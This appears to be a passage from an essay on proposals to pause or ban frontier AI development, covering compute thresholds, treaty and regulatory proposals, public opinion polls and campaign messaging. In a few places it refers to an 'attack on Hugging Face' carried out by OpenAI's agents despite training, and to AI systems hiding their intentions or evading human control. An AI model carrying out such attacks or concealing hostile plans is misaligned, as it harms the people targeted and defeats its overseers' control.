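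Existing models would improve even during a pause. As chips became cheaper, users could have a model try many answers to a question, compare them and check its own work. The campaign's ban on developing stronger models would not clearly cover getting better results from existing ones in this way.

Belrose also argued that a pause would hinder safety research. Researchers learn by testing a model, finding a fault and trying a correction, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Much of the theory they produced then, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned out to be of little use. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

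Events have supported this argument but not the optimism that went with it. Researchers could not have used a model as weak as GPT-4 to study anything like the attack on Hugging Face. But Belrose also argued that developers could already align GPT-4 well, and that training would almost surely make secret hostile plans less likely because it adjusts everything inside the model. OpenAI had the same access to its agents' internals, and training did not prevent the attack. Researchers do learn about new dangers from stronger models, partly because those models create them. During a pause, researchers would still have had plenty to do, since nobody could fully explain how existing models worked.

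### How long could a stop last?

The campaign wanted an open-ended ban. Belrose referred readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, who thought that even a pause intended to be short might never end. Barnett put the chance of an AI ban lasting more than ten years, with no predictable end, at between 10 and 50 per cent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. By contrast, biologists voluntarily halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and soon lifted the halt.

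Colbourn's petition tied the end of a halt to progress on safety, but that might not prevent this. Barnett's problem with such conditions was that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, particularly one that might hide its intentions. Manheim suggested a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would approve small systems quickly. This would replace a single decision to end the pause with many smaller ones. Belrose feared that such a regulator would slow safety research too, as the FDA slows medical research.

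A long ban would also become more intrusive. Barnett thought that 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. A training run of that size cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two or three years. If small groups could afford such runs, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers as well as large data centres, and perhaps suppress the publication of research. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades might need a global police state, though he was unsure and did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting one. Belrose thought that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because it risked permanent tyranny.

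This objection is serious for the campaign's open-ended ban but weak for a stop of several years, because frontier training would still need thousands of specialised chips during that time. Carrying on without a ban does not keep power dispersed either. The campaign warned in its October submission that Google, Microsoft and Meta could use AI to dominate one market after another. Although the campaign did not propose it, a parliament could reduce the risk of the ban becoming permanent by making it expire unless parliament voted to renew it.

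Better algorithms create a related problem, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. One study of image recognition estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell by half about every nine months. If language models improved as quickly, a developer could do with 10²³ FLOP after three years what had previously taken 1.6 × 10²⁴. The campaign's limit was already out of date when it was proposed, because Meta had reported in February 2023 that LLaMA-13B, trained with just under 10²³ FLOP, beat GPT-3 on most tests.

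The campaign acknowledged that algorithms would improve and proposed letting a minister ban particular technologies once somebody had identified them as dangerous. But by then the technologies would exist, and people might already have copied them. Lowering the threshold every year or so, as Yudkowsky had suggested, would fit the campaign's reasoning better.

### Two later proposals

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that addresses several of these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. GPT-3 would fall in the monitored range, while a new model on the scale of GPT-4 would need about 20 times the permitted compute. The treaty is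 therefore much stricter on development than the campaign's limit, though people could keep using existing models.

The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Owners would have to accept monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are worth perhaps half a million dollars in total. An unmonitored cluster of 16 would have to run continuously for about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Control over chips would also limit the overhang. To deal with better algorithms, the treaty would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This ban would close the gap in the campaign's proposal, but it would require governments to police ideas as well as chips, which is what Barnett feared. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the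 political will did not exist.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but now wants the law to enforce delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. His proposal would also let governments block training runs they considered too risky, and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is aimed at the self-accelerating AI research that worries Christiano.

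Amodei's plan avoids some of the objections to a long ban. Safety researchers could study each new model, and little unused computing power would build up in three months. A country could also impose the delay on its own without losing its lead, if its companies were more than three months ahead of foreign rivals. But three months may be too short to understand a new model, and a fixed wait would end regardless. The power to block training matters more, because a government could use it to stop development for as long as the danger remained. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge would be harder to make if officials, rather than the companies, decided which risks were too great and when work could resume.

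## Does the public want AI development stopped?

A government that stopped frontier AI would need voters to accept the drawbacks, and the Campaign for AI Safety tried to show that they would. Its main evidence was a poll it commissioned from the Australian company Roy Morgan, which surveyed 1,481 people aged 16 and over by text message from 9 to 11 August 2023.

### The campaign's poll

According to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), 57 per cent of Australians surveyed thought that AI creates more problems than it solves, and 43 per cent thought the opposite. Women were more pessimistic than men (62 per cent against 52), and people over 50 were more pessimistic than those under 35. Twenty per cent said AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 80 per cent said it does not.

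Half the sample saw the statement that AI "creates more problems than it solves", and the other half saw the reverse, that it solves more than it creates. Pollsters do this because some people agree with almost anything they read. Suppose opinion is evenly split, but ten people in every hundred, five from each side, agree with whichever statement they see. Then 55 per cent of the first half will agree that AI creates more problems, and 55 per cent of the second half will agree that it solves more. Either version alone would overstate agreement by five points, but the errors cancel when the pollster combines the two halves.

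The extinction question had no reversed version and was worded more loosely. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably answer yes or no. The published results contain no "don't know" group, although a tenth or more of respondents choose that answer in many AI polls. The 20 per cent figure therefore shows that a sizeable minority took the idea seriously, but not how likely they thought extinction was.

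In Roy Morgan's press release, Samoylov said the poll "suggests that people want government regulation" to deal with job losses, misuse and unforeseen problems. He added that the government had no time to delay regulation, "nor to delay banning the development of dangerous AI". The poll gives some support to the first statement. When Roy Morgan asked people to explain their answers, the need for regulation was the second most common reason for pessimism, after job losses. But Roy Morgan did not ask about a ban or a moratorium. Someone who fears for their job might want retraining or a tax on automation without objecting to a more capable model.

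The campaign also ran its own surveys. In *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until early 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman said he was uncertain about the quality of two of the campaign's surveys.

### Polls that asked about a stop

Other pollsters did ask about stopping AI. AI Impacts' list includes American polls by YouGov, Public First and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. Noetel, Saeri and Graham surveyed 1,141 Australians for *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (2024).

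Two later polls covered more advanced systems. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults, and the Future of Life Institute summarized that poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely American voters.

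| Poll | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, US, March 2023 | "Banning new research into AI" | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | "A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | A pause on some AI research, after a short case for each side | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, July 2023 | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |
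| Noetel and colleagues, Australia, early 2024 | A six-month pause so that regulators can catch up | About 67% | Not given |
| Bryson Gillette, US, autumn 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | 64% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | The same ban, against compulsory safety measures | 21% | 66% |

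In every poll that offered a pause, more people supported it than opposed it, though the margin depended on the wording. In another YouGov poll that April, 69 per cent backed a six-month pause after reading an argument for it. When Rethink Priorities told people only that "some" technology leaders had signed the March letter and that others disagreed, 51 per cent were in favour.

Support fell much further when Public First asked about a ban, but its question covered all new research, which went well beyond the campaign's proposal. People favoured the "legally enforced pause" by about two to one. That option was closer to the campaign's demand, although "pause" implies an end and the campaign did not specify one.

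Americans also worried less about AI than their support for a pause suggests. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31 per cent expected the reverse. Only 4 per cent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent picked nuclear war. In daily life, 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all. Rethink Priorities warned that people may answer such questions with "pseudo-opinions" invented on the spot about a subject they have hardly considered.

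Estimates of extinction risk varied with the format of the question. When Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. An earlier Public First poll offered six options for roughly the same period and got a median of 1 per cent.

### Superintelligence and the alternatives to a ban

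By 2025 pollsters were asking about the systems that worried Samoylov most. Bryson Gillette described "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including improving themselves. It also told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. Thirty per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop such systems. Another 34 per cent would allow development only after confirmation that people could control the technology and make it safe.

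These people had just read about dangers that many of them had probably never considered. But ignorance of AI does not explain their caution. Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge of current AI, and 79 per cent of high scorers called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers.

The 64 per cent who backed an immediate pause were less committed to it than they appear. Respondents rated each policy separately and could support several. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73 per cent support, and even regulating AI the way governments regulate software was more popular overall than the pause. Many people must therefore have supported both a pause and rules that would let companies continue developing AI.

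The June 2026 poll made voters choose between a ban and other policies. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research had proved them safe, which is close to what the campaign wanted. It easily beat having no regulation but lost to "regulatory guardrails" by three to one, and it lost among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the pollster interpreted support for the ban as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated.

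That interpretation fits the numbers, but the wording of the question favoured guardrails. The survey described them as measures that would prevent AI from helping to build biological weapons and "from evading human control". If the campaign was right that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, voters were comparing a ban with guardrails that companies could not provide. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. A voter could agree with that and still choose guardrails, believing that they would provide the control. The poll also came a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the disclosure may have made that belief harder to hold.

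Australians have had fewer chances to express a view on a stop. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults for Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) that January and offered them three approaches to regulation, none of which was a halt. Thirty-six per cent chose "strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", up from 28 per cent five months earlier. Fifty-three per cent preferred a balance between protection and innovation, and 5 per cent wanted minimal rules. When Talbot Mills asked the middle group which way they leaned, the total for strict rules rose to 69 per cent. Nearly two-thirds said that AI was moving too fast, but people who think so may want it slowed rather than stopped. The AI Policy Institute did not separate these views in early 2024, when it reported that 56 per cent of American voters wanted progress "stopped or significantly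 slowed".

### What would count as a mandate?

Advocates on both sides of such polls often claim a mandate. The Future of Life Institute saw a "clear mandate" in its 2025 results, although the mandate it described was for cautious development under strong oversight. The word can mean that most people agree with a policy when a pollster describes it, that they care enough to change their vote over it, or that they have elected a government that promised it.

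The polls support a mandate for a temporary pause in the weakest of these senses, and they support one for strict regulation more firmly. They do not support a mandate for an open-ended ban when respondents can also choose regulation.

There is much less evidence that AI changes votes. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reported that fewer than 1 per cent of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. In the Australian survey of January 2026, AI came eighth in importance among ten mostly technological issues, well behind digital privacy and the future of employment.

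A politician can safely ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention, officials and organised interests settle policy between them, which favours an industry with money for lobbying. The campaign's own petition drew only a few dozen signatures, which shows that people may agree with a cause but do little to support it.

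Public attention to AI may be growing. In June 2026, 74 per cent of likely American voters expected it to become a more important political issue. In a discussion in The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make voters care. The magazine's data director compared this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, saying that polls did not show how badly its loss would hurt Republicans until it happened.

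No party has won power in Australia on a promise to stop frontier AI. Parliaments often legislate on matters that nobody campaigned on, so this would not prevent a ban, but a government imposing one could not claim that voters had asked for it at an election.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". Five Nobel laureates signed it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute. Under this proposal, companies would need public support to build superintelligence. Polls in which most people say "not until it is safe" are better evidence that this support is missing than that voters would accept every downside of a ban.

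### Which warnings persuade people?

The Campaign for AI Safety knew that it had to change people's opinions. In early 2023 Samoylov planned a handbook on how to communicate extinction risk and argue for a moratorium, and he invited supporters to submit narratives for testing in surveys. The campaign also tested other names for the technology because "God-like AI" had done poorly, especially with older people.

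It found that "killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" caused more concern but less agreement, while "superintelligent AI species" and a comparison of people facing AI to two-year-olds facing adults were easier to accept but less worrying. No phrase beat "godlike AI" on both measures, and it did better without a hyphen. The campaign adopted it as a working term, particularly for younger audiences. The campaign's newsletter gave no scores or sample sizes, and reacting to a phrase is quite different from deciding to sign a petition.

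Trippenbach and colleagues tested something closer to that decision. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate every message highly.

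Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, though it did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it ranked low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented event with their own lives. The test cannot show which explanation is right, and it measures only relative appeal, so a message in last place might still move some people.

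The Bryson Gillette poll, conducted the same month, appears to contradict this, because 66 per cent called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But it is easier to accept a reason when a pollster presents it than to act on it. Australians show the same gap. Although 68 per cent were at least moderately concerned about AI becoming conscious and escaping control, only 10 per cent named loss of control when Talbot Mills asked for the single biggest risk, and twice as many named jobs.

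A campaign like Samoylov's could respond by talking about jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They expect public attention to everyday harms to create demand for rules against the larger ones. That may not happen, because a parliament could satisfy worried parents with age limits on chatbots, and worried workers with retraining, while frontier development continued. The message might also attract fewer supporters than hoped, since people in the researchers' focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter.

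In focus groups in July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious found that a message worked with both conservatives and liberals if it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with catastrophe (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Campaigners in 2023 had no such attack to cite. However, the message was an argument for safety guardrails, and Engagious did not show that it would win support for a ban.

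### The dispute over mass outreach

These findings bear on the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum over whether to address a mass audience at all. The commenter who feared that doing so could harm later efforts was also "especially excited" about Samoylov's narrative testing, which is reasonable because tests can catch a bad message before many people hear it. The commenter who thought delay could be lethal pointed out that companies were already building data centres full of Nvidia's H100 chips.

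On 29 September 2023 Holly Elmore, an AI safety advocate, led a protest at Meta's headquarters against the company's release of model weights, the numbers others need to run and alter a model. The Campaign for AI Safety praised the protest in its October newsletter, which also cited a British poll in which 60 per cent endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

Such protests are meant to turn passive agreement into something politicians notice, so low public attention is a reason to hold them. There is little sign that they achieved this in 2023. YouGov found 58 per cent support for a six-month pause in April and the same in August, after months of protests, open letters and press coverage. The publicity did not produce an obvious backlash either, but the cautious commenter was worried about relations with policymakers, which a poll of the public does not measure.

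Many people in the field have since decided in favour of outreach. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who make videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips learned how to warn their audiences that AI could wipe out humanity. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, that is the hardest version of the message to persuade people of.
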